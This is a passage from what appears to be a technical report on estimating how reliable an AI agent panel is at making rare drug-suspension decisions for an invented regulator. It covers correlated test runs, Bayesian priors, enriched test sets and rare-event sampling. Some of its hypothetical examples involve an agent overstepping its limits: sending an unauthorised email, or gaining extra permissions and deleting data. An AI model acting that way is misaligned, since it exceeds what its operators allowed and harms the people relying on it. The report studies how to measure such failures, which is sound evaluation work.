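where σ_b² is the variance between cases and σ_w² is the variance between runs of the same case. More runs shrink only the second term. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variance that lies between cases, so the runs carry as much information as

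nT / (1 + (T − 1)ρ)

independent cases. For ten files, 30 runs and a correlation of 0.8, that is 300/24.2, or about 12. Even a million runs of each file would be worth only 12.5 cases.

Mustahsan and colleagues ran two OpenAI models 64 times on each question in GAIA. The correlation between runs on the same question ranged from 0.304, for GPT-4o on the hardest questions, to 0.774, for GPT-5 on the easiest. 300 runs on ten files would give about as much information as single runs on 31 cases at the lowest correlation, or 13 at the highest. They therefore advise evaluators with a fixed budget to add cases before adding more runs per case. In their example of 400 runs, running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten tasks 40 times each.

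If every run is correct, the scores don't vary, so the regulator can't estimate ρ from them. It could use a value of 0.8 based on other signals, which would give an upper limit of roughly 21%, but counting ten cases and reporting 26% is safer.

Some evaluators still treat repeated runs of the same case as separate cases. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, ran each of 90 safety prompts 100 times per model and modelled the 9,000 responses as independent trials. Broadwater acknowledges that this may understate the uncertainty. If the correlation between responses to the same prompt were 0.5, the 9,000 responses would carry about as much information as 178 independent ones. For one comparison, Broadwater avoided the problem by resampling whole prompts to calculate the error bars. Mustahsan and colleagues also give a simpler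 formula that divides by the total number of runs, which contradicts their own advice. With ten files, 30 runs of each and a correlation of 0.8, that formula would make the standard error about five times too small. Tunctürk and colleagues avoided treating runs as independent in their chemical trial.

Repeated runs are still the best way to find intermittent failures. If the panel misses a particular suspension on one run in 20, a single run has a 5% chance of revealing the failure, and 30 runs have a 79% chance. Broadwater found that every model had fewer prompts with a perfect record after repeated runs than after three.

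### These files, or files like them

The 300 runs do measure precisely how well the panel handles those ten files. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, February 2026), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues call this benchmark accuracy. They distinguish it from generalised accuracy, which is performance on all the potential test items similar to those in the benchmark.

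An interval for generalised accuracy is wider than one for benchmark accuracy because it has to allow for chance in which items ended up in the test. The researchers evaluated 22 models on three benchmarks. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A buyer would have had no good reason to prefer either model in such a pair for new questions. The regulator needs generalised accuracy too, because it will never have to decide the same ten signals again.

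Keller and colleagues recommend considering a generalised linear mixed model. In a simple version, the log-odds that a system answers correctly equal its ability minus the question's difficulty, and the model treats the difficulties as random draws from one distribution. Fitting the model to all the runs together gives estimates of ability, difficulty and both kinds of variance. When its assumptions fit the data, the model gives narrower intervals for generalised accuracy than simple averages do.

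A small number of cases can also show differences that an average hides. In NIST's example, a set of models scored about 83% both on reading tables and on spotting logical fallacies. On the table task, the models were more consistent on each question, but their scores varied more between questions. Adding questions would therefore help more on that task than on the fallacy task, and repeating runs would help less.

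A mixed model won't help when a test has ten suspensions and no misses. The analyst can't estimate from these data how difficulty varies among suspensions, so the answer would depend largely on the distribution they assumed.

### Two reasonable priors

Bayesian methods put such assumptions in the open. The regulator starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible miss rates, and updates it with the test results. A convenient choice is the Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), which behaves roughly like a record of a misses and b correct decisions. After x misses in n cases, it becomes

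Beta(a + x, b + n − x)

and its mean is the first number divided by the sum of the two.

Suppose two assessors look at the ten clean suspensions. The first knows nothing useful about this version of the panel and starts with Beta(1, 1), which treats every miss rate as equally likely. The second points out that the previous version handled 48 suspensions without a miss and that only the prompts have changed. Adding those 48 cases gives a prior of Beta(1, 49).

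| | First assessor | Second assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Average miss rate before the test | 50% | 2% |
| Average miss rate after 10 clean cases | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Miss rate is 95% likely to be below | 24% | 5% |
| Chance of getting the next 10 right | 52% | 86% |

Both assessors calculated correctly. They disagree about whether the old version's record is evidence about the new one, and ten cases are too few to settle that. If the panel got 400 suspensions right, the choice of prior would hardly matter, since the 95% figures would be 0.74% and 0.67%.

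The regulator should publish both columns, because readers who saw only the second might credit the ten-case test with knowledge that came mostly from the earlier 48 cases. Neither assessor can yet support a claim that missed suspensions are within the regulator's 2% limit.

### Taking the worst prior

The safety committee may be unwilling to commit to a complete prior. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) presents a method that lets assessors state only the beliefs they have evidence for. It then reports the worst result across all priors that fit those beliefs.

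Suppose the committee is 80% sure that the miss rate is at most 2% and won't say anything more. Before the test, the worst prior consistent with this belief puts 80% probability on a miss rate of exactly 2% and 20% on a panel that always fails. Under that prior, the chance of getting ten suspensions right is 0.8 × 0.98^10, or 65%.

After ten correct decisions, that prior is no longer the worst, because a panel that always fails couldn't have produced them. The worst prior now puts the 20% on a miss rate of about 9%. A panel with that miss rate has a fair chance of getting the first ten cases right but is likely to get at least one of the next ten wrong. The chance of ten more correct decisions is at least 77%.

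The answer depends on what the committee asks. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) applies the worst-case approach to confidence that a failure rate is at or below a limit. If the committee asks how sure it can be that the miss rate is at most 2%, the worst-case answer stays at 80%, even after a thousand cases without a miss. The remaining 20% of the probability could lie on miss rates just above 2%, where a clean record is almost as likely as it is at 2%.

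A single miss would reduce the worst-case chance of ten more correct decisions to zero, however many the panel has already got right. The 80% could all lie on a miss rate of zero, which the miss rules out, leaving only the 20% about which the committee has said nothing. Salako and Muhammad argue that this isn't excessive caution, because the committee stated no belief that would exclude such an outcome. To avoid it, the committee would need evidence for a more detailed prior, such as one that gives a probability that the miss rate is above 20%.

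More cautious assumptions also increase the number of cases needed. Salako and Muhammad calculated how many clean cases an assessor needs for a 99% chance that the next 46 are clean. With a uniform prior, the number is 4,602. When they kept only a few features of that prior and assumed the worst case for the rest, it rose to between about 39,000 and 47,000. They also cite earlier findings that small departures from independence can change conservative results significantly.

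### A range of priors for language models

Imprecise-probability methods also use a set of priors, but they report the whole range of answers. A narrow range shows that the choice of prior hardly matters. If the regulator used the two assessors' priors as the ends of its range of priors, it would report a 52% to 86% chance that the system gets the next ten suspensions right.

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, November 2025) applies this approach to language models with a method called HIP-LLM. The method sorts tasks into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and splits each domain into subdomains. It weights the results by the operational profile and estimates reliability over a given number of future tasks.

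An assessor using HIP-LLM can start with a vague belief, such as that a model succeeds on 80% to 90% of reasoning tasks, and give it about as much weight as 30 to 100 observations. HIP-LLM then tries many priors that match this belief and reports the lowest and highest results.

The researchers tested HIP-LLM on simulated data with a true success rate of 58.6%. With 100 to 1,000 cases in each subdomain and the correct operational profile, its central estimates ranged from 57.4% to 58.2%. With ten times as much data, the range shrank to about a tenth of a percentage point, as expected when data outweigh the priors. But two of the three central ranges for the larger samples lie outside the method's 90% intervals, which shouldn't happen, so those results need checking. Even the smaller samples were at least ten times larger than the regulator's.

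Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say that HIP-LLM isn't suitable for agentic workflows in which memory or tool use links one task to the next. Clearing the panel's memory before each file would remove only some of these links, because different signals can still rely on the same outdated document.

### When to borrow from routine cases

HIP-LLM also lets a subdomain with few cases borrow from related ones, which statisticians call partial pooling. This is attractive for the regulator, which has about 390 routine signals a year. In a simplified version, the estimated miss rate is

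(νμ + x) / (ν + n)

where μ is the failure rate on routine signals, ν (nu) is the number of suspension cases that the routine record is worth, and x is the number of misses in n suspensions. Suppose the panel fails on 1% of routine signals and has missed one suspension in ten. Without borrowing, the estimate is 10%. If the routine record is worth ten suspensions, it is 5.5%, and if it is worth 90, it is 1.9%. In the last case, the missed suspension has almost vanished from the estimate.

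The benchmark scores that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues collected show how borrowing can go wrong. They grouped two sets of reading-comprehension questions into one domain. Three of their four models scored within seven percentage points on the two sets, but GPT-4o scored 91% on one and 55% on the other, a result Zhao also cites. If an evaluator had had plenty of questions from the first set and only ten from the second, borrowing from the first would have helped with three models but badly misled the evaluator about GPT-4o.

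Borrowing evidence from routine cases makes sense when the same step can fail in the same way in rare ones. The aggregator collects three opinions whether or not any of them proposes suspension. If it handles 400 signals without losing an opinion, the upper limit on the rate of that failure is about 0.75%, and the regulator can reasonably apply that limit to suspensions. A reviewer that copies figures accurately from routine files will probably also copy them accurately from suspension files in the same format.

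Suspension decisions are different because most routine signals end in no action. A panel that is too reluctant to suspend would do well on routine signals and badly on the ten cases that call for suspension, so borrowing from the routine results would make its suspension decisions look more reliable than they are. The regulator should keep the suspension estimate separate unless it has evidence that the two error rates move together, for example because earlier versions that did better on routine signals also missed fewer suspensions.

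### The argument against relying on tests alone

Engineers faced this problem long before language models, in software for aircraft and nuclear reactors. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, one copy would fail on average once every ten billion hours, or about 1.14 million years. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for a failure.

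They also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from the improvement testers see as they fix faults. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over the first six fixes. If that trend continued, the testers would need to fix 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions and use the majority answer. If each version failed once in 100,000 hours and the failures were independent, two would almost never fail together. But if a shared mistake made two fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it, and testers who assumed independence would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred. The regulator would have the same difficulty proving that its three reviewers never share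 a rare error.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian methods. If an observer starts with no useful prior knowledge and a system runs for a period t₀ without failing, the chance that it runs for a further period t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After one year without a grave failure, the regulator can therefore give only even odds that the next year will also pass without one. To put the chance at 95%, the regulator would first need 19 such years. An observer who wants to be confident sooner must start with a strong belief that the system is reliable, and that belief needs evidence of its own.

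*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related systems, recognises that it is very hard to demonstrate ultra-high reliability by statistical testing. The regulator's 2% limit is less demanding, but suspensions are so rare that meeting it is also hard to demonstrate this way.

### What other evidence can add

Littlewood and Strigini considered several kinds of evidence that engineers have besides test results, and found that each helps less than one might hope. One kind is the supplier's record. If all n of a supplier's earlier projects met the target, and nothing else is known about its methods, the chance that the next one does is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, so there is still an 8% chance that the next system misses the target. Even that assumes the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood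 and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software.

A mathematical proof can establish that a program matches its specification, but the specification may describe the real world incorrectly, and the proof itself may contain an error. Combining a good record with a long failure-free test gives more confidence than either alone, but Littlewood and Strigini didn't expect a dramatic improvement.

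In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back after 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini still held their main conclusion but denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence. They were also more specific about a promising kind of evidence, distinguishing evidence that a program rarely fails from evidence that it has no faults at all. Careful design and proof mostly support the claim that a program has no faults.

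Suppose the aggregator is a short program that counts opinions, and the regulator has inspected it and is 90% sure that it has no faults. If it then handles ten cases correctly, the worst-case method gives at least a 97% chance that it handles the next ten, and at least a 90% chance that it never fails. No realistic number of tests could support the second figure. The three reviewers are language models, and nobody could seriously claim that they have no faults, so this argument doesn't apply to them.

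Past errors are a reason to be cautious about such arguments. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that expensive analyses supporting claims of very rare accidents often turn out to be wrong. Anyone who is 90% confident that a program is perfect should therefore base that figure on how often inspectors who made similar claims were right. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that hardly anyone records this, or even how often "proved" properties turn out to be false.

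Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs but that testers can run quickly. If a system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, testers could reach the aviation target in 16 days. The panel receives suspensions at about that rate, but those 16 days of testing would require some 14 million inputs, each with a known correct answer. The regulator's target is much easier, and the panel could probably work through 149 extra suspension files in a few days. The regulator would still have to find or construct those files, show that they resemble real suspensions, and get assessors to agree on the answers.

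## Producing test evidence for rare decisions

To support its 2% limit, the regulator would need 149 suspension files without a miss, and only about ten arrive each year. It also wants to know how often a reviewer agent would do something badly wrong on a routine file, such as sending a manufacturer an unauthorised email. (The regulator, its panel and their figures remain invented.)

These questions need different tests. Suspensions are rare cases, so the regulator needs more suspension files. The email is a rare failure on an ordinary case. Routine files are plentiful, but if the agent sends such an email once in 100,000 runs, the regulator needs either a very large number of runs or a way to make the failure more common. A test on 149 new suspension files would probably not produce the email.

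### Where rare cases can come from

| Source | Example for the panel | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed past decision | The file on a suspended drug, as it stood that day | The evidence is real | The model may already know what happened |
| Expert-written scenario | An invented drug contaminated at one factory | It can cover events that haven't happened yet | The clues may be too neat |
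| Altered real case | A routine file with more liver failures | It shows the effect of one change | The change may contradict the rest of the file |
| Simulation | A program that releases test results only when the panel asks | It tests what the panel looks for | The program may not behave like a real manufacturer |

A replay should contain only what the assessors knew when they decided. A summary written after the suspension, for example, could give the panel the answer. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes how researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center tested an OpenAI model on actual emergency cases and graded its diagnoses at three moments, from triage to admission. The regulator could limit hindsight in a similar way by freezing each file after the first reports, after the manufacturer's reply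 and just before the decision. This would also show how early the panel would have proposed suspension.

Hindsight can affect the answer key too. A later trial may prove that a drug was harmful even if the evidence the assessors had didn't justify suspending it. The regulator should ask assessors who weren't involved in the original decision to judge the frozen file.

Leakage, where test cases or their answers get into a model's training data, is a harder problem. Any model trained on public text will probably know that Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, so a correct recommendation on the Vioxx file wouldn't show that the panel can weigh evidence. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that researchers couldn't fully rule out that the chatbots had already seen their standardised cases.

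The regulator can remove names and dates from a file and then ask the model to identify the drug. If it succeeds, the file isn't a fair test. If it fails, leakage is less likely, but the model may still respond to a familiar pattern without being able to name the drug. Suspensions decided after the model's training data ends are safer test cases, but there may be only a handful.

Keeping test files private also protects a test from leakage. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme, launched in July 2026, that tests models on datasets their developers can't see. The programme starts with models that handle images and text, in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video. NIST warns that results on its few early datasets may not predict performance in other applications. Keeping files private doesn't make a test cover more kinds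 of case, and it can't help with decisions that are already public.

Altering a case can show what a system responds to. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) describes a study of real emergency records by researchers at UT Southwestern Medical Center. They paired patients who looked equally sick on arrival, although only one of each pair later got worse, and asked AI models which patient to prioritise. Then they changed a single detail. Across 221,556 tests, a stigmatising detail pushed some high-risk patients down the queue. Because the researchers knew which patient had got worse, they didn't need experts to agree on the answer.

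The regulator could take a routine file and raise the number of liver failures from 3 to 30. It would have to change the number everywhere it appears, or the panel might fail because the summary contradicts a table. Assessors would also have to decide whether the new file warrants suspension. Twenty versions of one file share nearly all their evidence, so they are closer to one case than to twenty.

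Experts who write scenarios know where the problem is and tend to include the decisive clue but leave out the many pages of routine material that would surround it in a real file. Synthetic cases like those in OpenMTB-Audit have the same weakness. To check for it, the regulator could mix invented files with real ones and ask new assessors to tell them apart. If the assessors do much better than chance, they can explain how they recognized the invented files.

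All four sources can leave out the same kind of case. Past decisions include only the dangers the regulator noticed. If all of last year's suspensions involved liver damage, replaying or altering them won't test the panel on contaminated batches or falsified trial data. The regulator should list the possible reasons for a suspension, count its test files for each, and write scenarios for any reason that has none. Those scenarios would show whether the panel can handle such a case but not how often one will occur.

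### Hard cases and typical cases

The choice of cases can change how large an AI system's advantage appears. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO, which Microsoft AI announced in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The benchmark includes 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, turned into simulated consultations. MAI-DxO or a physician starts with a short summary, then asks questions and orders tests. A separate model holds the full case and reveals each finding only when asked.

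EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* gives these results:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex journal cases | 83% | 36% | 47 points |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% | 33 points |

The physicians' 36% is with textbooks and online references. Without them, they scored 22%.

Lapid (2026), in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, correctly reported that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex journal cases. On typical emergency cases, it was about 1.7 times as accurate. If 1% of a hospital's patients resembled the journal cases and the rest resembled the emergency cases, the expected difference in accuracy would be about 33 percentage points, and the journal cases would hardly affect it. They would matter much more to a clinic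 that sees only undiagnosed patients.

The physicians did better on typical cases than on complex ones, as expected, but MAI-DxO did slightly worse on the typical cases. Journal cases may suit an AI system because editors choose instructive cases with a clear diagnosis, or because some appeared in its training data. The two scores aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

Microsoft compared the system with individual physicians, not teams of specialists, and the simulation didn't measure whether patients would have recovered. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess in which patients will interact with the system and physicians will assess them independently.

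A similar simulation would suit the medicines panel, because it would test whether the panel asks for missing liver tests before proposing suspension. The designer would have to decide what the simulator returns when the panel asks for a test that nobody ran, since a made-up normal result may change the right answer.

### Reweighting an enriched test set

A random sample of 200 signals would include only about five suspensions. The regulator can instead build an enriched test set, which contains more rare cases than the panel would meet in use. Suppose it tests 100 signals that warrant suspension and 100 routine ones:

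| Kind of signal | Tested | Failures | Failure rate | Share in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warrants suspension | 100 | 20 | 20% | 2.5% |
| Routine | 100 | 2 | 2% | 97.5% |

The panel failed on 22 of 200 signals, or 11%, but this figure describes a regulator for which half of all signals warrant suspension. To estimate the failure rate in use, the evaluator weights each group by its share of the operational profile:

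0.025 × 20% + 0.975 × 2% = 0.5% + 1.95% = 2.45%

The regulator should report both the 2.45% and the 20%. The total is below the 3% limit for any failure, even though the panel fails on a fifth of the most important signals. If it failed on 40% of them, the total would be 2.95%, still below the limit.

Enrichment gives a fairly good estimate for suspensions, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 29%. The total is much less certain because it depends mainly on the two routine failures. The interval for the routine rate is about 0.2% to 7%, so even if the 20% rate for suspensions were exact, the total could be from about 0.7% to 7.4%. Routine files are easy to find, so the regulator should test more of them. With 20 failures in 1,000 routine files, the range for the total would narrow to about 1.7% to 3.5%.

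The 20% also depends on where the rare files came from. Suppose 40 were replays, with 4 failures, and 60 were expert-written scenarios, with 16. The failure rate is then 10% for the replays and 27% for the scenarios, and the 20% is the average for the evaluator's mix of the two. If the replays are more like future suspensions, 10% is the better estimate and the total falls to 2.2%.

The evaluator should also clear the panel's memory between files. Otherwise, the panel might learn from the test that half of all signals end in suspension and propose suspension more often.

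### Making a rare failure common

Enrichment doesn't help with the unauthorised email, because the regulator doesn't know which routine files, if any, make it more likely. The regulator may not need to measure very rare failures, because at 400 signals a year, a failure with a one-in-a-million chance per signal would occur about once in 2,500 years.

A supplier with many customers has more reason to worry about rare failures. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At that rate, a failure that happens once in a million messages would happen about 2,500 times a day.

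A tester would need about 100 million outputs to count 100 such failures directly. Importance sampling needs far fewer. The tester alters the model so that it fails often, then corrects the estimated failure rate for the alteration.

The correction is possible because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for each. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole output. For every output that contains the failure, the evaluator calculates

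weight = probability under the original model / probability under the altered model

The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of outputs.

Suppose the original model fails once in a million outputs and the altered model fails in 10% of them. If the alteration made every failing output 100,000 times more likely, each one has a weight of 1/100,000. A sample of 1,000 outputs from the altered model should contain about 100 failures, so the estimate is

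100 × (1/100,000) / 1,000 = 1/1,000,000

The evaluator has recovered the original rate from 1,000 outputs instead of 100 million.

### When a route to failure is missing

The calculation goes wrong if the altered model fails in only some of the ways that the original can. Suppose the original reviewer agent emails the manufacturer with its email tool in 0.4 of every million outputs, and by writing a script in 0.6 of every million. The altered model uses the email tool in 10% of outputs but writes the script in only one of every ten million.

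A sample of 1,000 outputs would then contain about 100 uses of the email tool and almost certainly no scripts. Each use of the tool has a weight of 0.4 in a million divided by 10%, or 4 in a million, so the estimate is 0.4 in a million, which is 60% too low. The evaluator can't detect this error from the sample, because it contains 100 failures with equal weights.

This estimator is still unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over endless repetitions, but that is of little help to someone who runs the test once. About once in 10,000 repetitions, the sample would include a script with a weight of 6, and the estimate would jump to 0.6%, which is 6,000 times too high.

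Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, found a similar problem in models that write code. In one example, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to compare secret tokens securely, but it occasionally still wrote a plain comparison, whose running time can leak the secret. A set of 2,000 runs usually contained no failures, so it could only put an upper limit on the failure rate.

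Their method, ALE, compares the model before and after fine-tuning and reverses the change until the failure is common. It then estimates how quickly the failure rate falls as the model is moved back toward the safer version. If the rate starts at 10% and falls tenfold with each of four steps back, the safer model's estimated rate is one in 100,000, assuming the trend holds the whole way.

Importance sampling was more accurate than following the trend on short expressions, where the failure takes one form. On longer functions, where it takes several forms, importance sampling sometimes made large errors that following the trend avoided. Of ALE's 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly counted rates. ALE needed up to about 1,000 labelled outputs to estimate rates as low as one in 100,000.

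### Iterative Unalignment

The hardest part of importance sampling is finding a suitable altered model. Some earlier methods learn from examples of the failure, which nobody has when the failure is very rare. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by separating the definition of the failure from the signal that guides the search.

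Suppose the failure is that an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes important data. A program can check whether this happened, but a yes-or-no answer gives no guidance when every output is a "no". The researchers suggest looking for something the failure requires, such as the delete command. The method then works in a loop:

1. Generate a batch of outputs from the current altered model.
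2. Adjust the model's internal parameters to make the delete command more likely.
3. Penalise changes that move the model too far from the original.
4. Strengthen or relax that penalty according to how uneven the weights are, then repeat.

It is safer for the guiding signal to be too broad than too narrow. If it also favours delete commands that fail for lack of permission, the evaluator only wastes some samples. If it is too narrow, it can exclude a whole route to failure, and the penalty can't restore that route.

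Yang and colleagues tested the method on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion, using GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a Gemma-2 model (about 2.6 billion). They had independent estimates of every probability to check against. The method worked best on events defined by whether particular tokens appeared in the output. For such events with probabilities below one in ten million, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, including the computing used for training.

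The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, the 95th-percentile error for events rarer than one in ten million averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. If the true rate is one in 100 million, an estimate of one in 1.6 billion is within that error. Such estimates are precise enough to distinguish a one-in-a-million failure from a one-in-a-billion one, but not to compare two similar models.

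Both models are tiny by current standards. The researchers explain that checking the estimates took so much sampling that it limited the size of model they could study. Their results show that the method can work when someone can verify the answer, but it is less clear how well it works on the large models that companies deploy.

### Splitting and extrapolation

Weighted ensembles, which Liu and colleagues adapted from physical simulation, leave the model unchanged. The program pauses partway through generating a set of outputs, groups them by how likely they look to end in failure, and devotes more computation to those that look more likely to fail.

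Suppose the program has 100 half-written outputs, each representing 1% of the total probability. Two look suspicious and 98 look harmless. The program continues 50 copies from each group. The suspicious group still represents 2% of the probability, so each of its copies counts for 0.04%. If five of those copies end in failure and no others do, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.04%, or 0.2%. At that rate, completing the original 100 outputs would have had an 82% chance of finding no failures.

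Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average however the program groups the outputs, but bad grouping makes it less precise. They use the model's internal activity to spot suspicious outputs early, but if a failure has no early signs, the program can't identify which outputs to copy. Copies of the same output also share its beginning, so 50 copies of two outputs provide less information than 50 separate ones.

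Importance sampling and weighted ensembles estimate how often a model fails on one fixed input, but a rare failure can also come from an unusual input. Suppose 399 of the regulator's 400 files each have a one-in-a-billion chance of causing the email and the other has a one-in-1,000 chance. That one file accounts for nearly all the risk, but an evaluator who tests 50 files at random has an 87.5% chance of missing it.

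Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address this by extrapolating from the worst inputs. They estimate the chance that each query in a test set produces the unwanted behaviour, take the ten highest, and fit a trend. In a simplified example, the worst query in 100 has a 10^-6 chance and the worst in 1,000 has a 10^-4 chance. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in queries, the forecasts are:

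| Number of queries | Chance for the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |

They tested this with model-written requests for instructions on making dangerous substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual figure 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses were large. A trend based on ten queries can change a lot if one of them is unusual. The method also assumes that test queries come from the same mix as the queries the system receives in use.

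| Method | What the evaluator needs | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative Unalignment | The model's parameters and a guiding signal | The altered model misses a route to failure |
| ALE | The model before and after fine-tuning, with token probabilities | The trend doesn't hold all the way back |
| Weighted ensembles | The ability to pause and copy outputs, and an early sign of failure | Few copies go to outputs that will fail |
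| Worst-query extrapolation | Test queries that match the ones in use | The ten worst queries are untypical |

Extrapolation is probably the most practical place for the regulator to start, because the regulator can do it by running the panel repeatedly on many files. However, the failure has to be common enough on some of those files to show up. The other methods need access that a supplier has but its customers usually don't.

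The safety committee should also decide which direction of error is worse. If the true rate is one in a million, an estimate of one in ten million could lead it to accept an unsafe panel, while an estimate of one in 100,000 could lead to unnecessary checks. Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared estimation methods on small models in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and found that the ranking depended on how heavily each kind of error counted. Their own method was generally better when both counted about equally, but a method that tended to overestimate could do better when underestimates counted much more. They also found that methods that search for inputs that cause the event often found none and returned the most dangerous underestimate, exactly zero.

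### Agents that use tools

Importance sampling can still work for agents that use tools, even though the evaluator doesn't know the probabilities of the tool results. If the database would give both models the same reply to the same query, the reply's probability cancels out of the importance weight.

Output length is a bigger obstacle. If the altered model makes each token in a 1,000-token output just 1% more likely, the weight is 1/1.01^1,000, or about 1 in 21,000. An agent may write tens of thousands of tokens in a case, so small differences in token probabilities can produce very uneven weights. In the panel, the evaluator would also have to multiply the weights of every agent whose model had changed.

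Splitting may suit agents better because their work has natural places to pause. The regulator could save the panel's state after the intake agent writes its summary, then run more continuations from summaries that contain an error. This requires a test environment that can restore every file, database and memory to the saved state. Liu and colleagues tested their method on text generation, so using it with a panel like this would be an experiment.

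Testers should also isolate an altered agent from real systems. For example, an agent that has been made 100,000 times more likely to email manufacturers shouldn't have a working email account.

The detector must also be extremely accurate. Suppose a judge model wrongly flags one ordinary output in 1,000. In the earlier example, each genuine failure had a weight of 1/100,000, but an ordinary output has a weight of about 1 because both models produce it about equally often. One false alarm among 1,000 outputs would therefore raise the estimate from one in a million to about one in 1,000. A rule that checks the email log is much safer, and Reichherzer and colleagues likewise used a program to recognise insecure code.

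### Failures nobody has defined

All these methods require someone to define the failure first. The regulator can estimate how often an agent emails a manufacturer only because somebody thought of that possibility.

To find other failures, the regulator could ask people to try to break the panel, give it strange files and read the logs of runs that look normal. Once someone finds a new failure, the regulator can define it and estimate its rate.

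Weighted ensembles let the evaluator reuse old outputs under a new definition of failure. If an assessor reading outputs from the email test notices that some reveal patients' names, the regulator can estimate how often this happens by adding up the weights of those outputs, without running the test again. The estimate may be imprecise, since the program chose which outputs to continue by how likely they were to end in an email. By contrast, old outputs from an altered model could miss the new failure almost completely.

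The regulator can't use its estimates for the failures on its list, even if they are low, to set an upper limit on the risk of other failures. It can reduce that risk by restricting what the agents can do. If a reviewer agent can't send messages outside the regulator, nobody needs to predict every reason it might send one.

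## Using real outcomes that come late or only after some decisions

So far, the regulator has scored the panel mainly against its assessors' judgments. What later happens to patients is a separate check, but it can take years to arrive, and for a suspended medicine it may never arrive. (The regulator, its panel and their figures remain invented.)

### A bad outcome can follow a good decision

Suppose the panel estimates a 20% chance that a diabetes drug causes liver failure. If it does, leaving the drug on sale for another year would injure about 50 patients. Suspending it would injure about 30 whether or not it causes liver failure, because patients would lose a treatment that works. The expected number of injuries is 10 (0.2 × 50) if the drug stays on sale and 30 if the regulator suspends it.

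The panel therefore recommends leaving the drug on sale. If 20% was a fair reading of the evidence, this was the right recommendation even if the drug turns out to be dangerous. The regulator should expect one in five such recommendations to leave a dangerous drug on sale.

Missing information, like luck, can make a sound judgement look wrong. A hospital may have held back a report that would have raised the 20% estimate to 70%, and the panel is at fault only if it should have asked for that report. Later actions also change outcomes. If the panel's warning leads doctors to test patients' livers every month and nobody falls ill, a correct warning will look like a false alarm. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that a prediction system changes how an organisation makes decisions, so evaluators should study its predictions,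 the final decisions and the outcomes together.

To judge a decision without hindsight, the regulator needs a record from the day the panel made it:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Evidence | The file as it stood on 3 March, and a list of missing tests |
| Options | No action, stronger warnings, suspension, or a month's wait for the tests |
| Probabilities | 20% that the drug causes liver failure |
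| Stakes | 50 injuries if a dangerous drug stays on sale, 30 if the regulator suspends it |
| What would change the recommendation | A probability above 60%, where the expected injuries are equal |

Software should lock this record before anyone learns the outcome. An assessor who doesn't know what happened can then judge whether 20% was reasonable, whether the panel overlooked an option, and whether the recommendation follows from the figures. The regulator should give assessors a mix of decisions that turned out well and badly, so that they can't assume every case they review ended badly.

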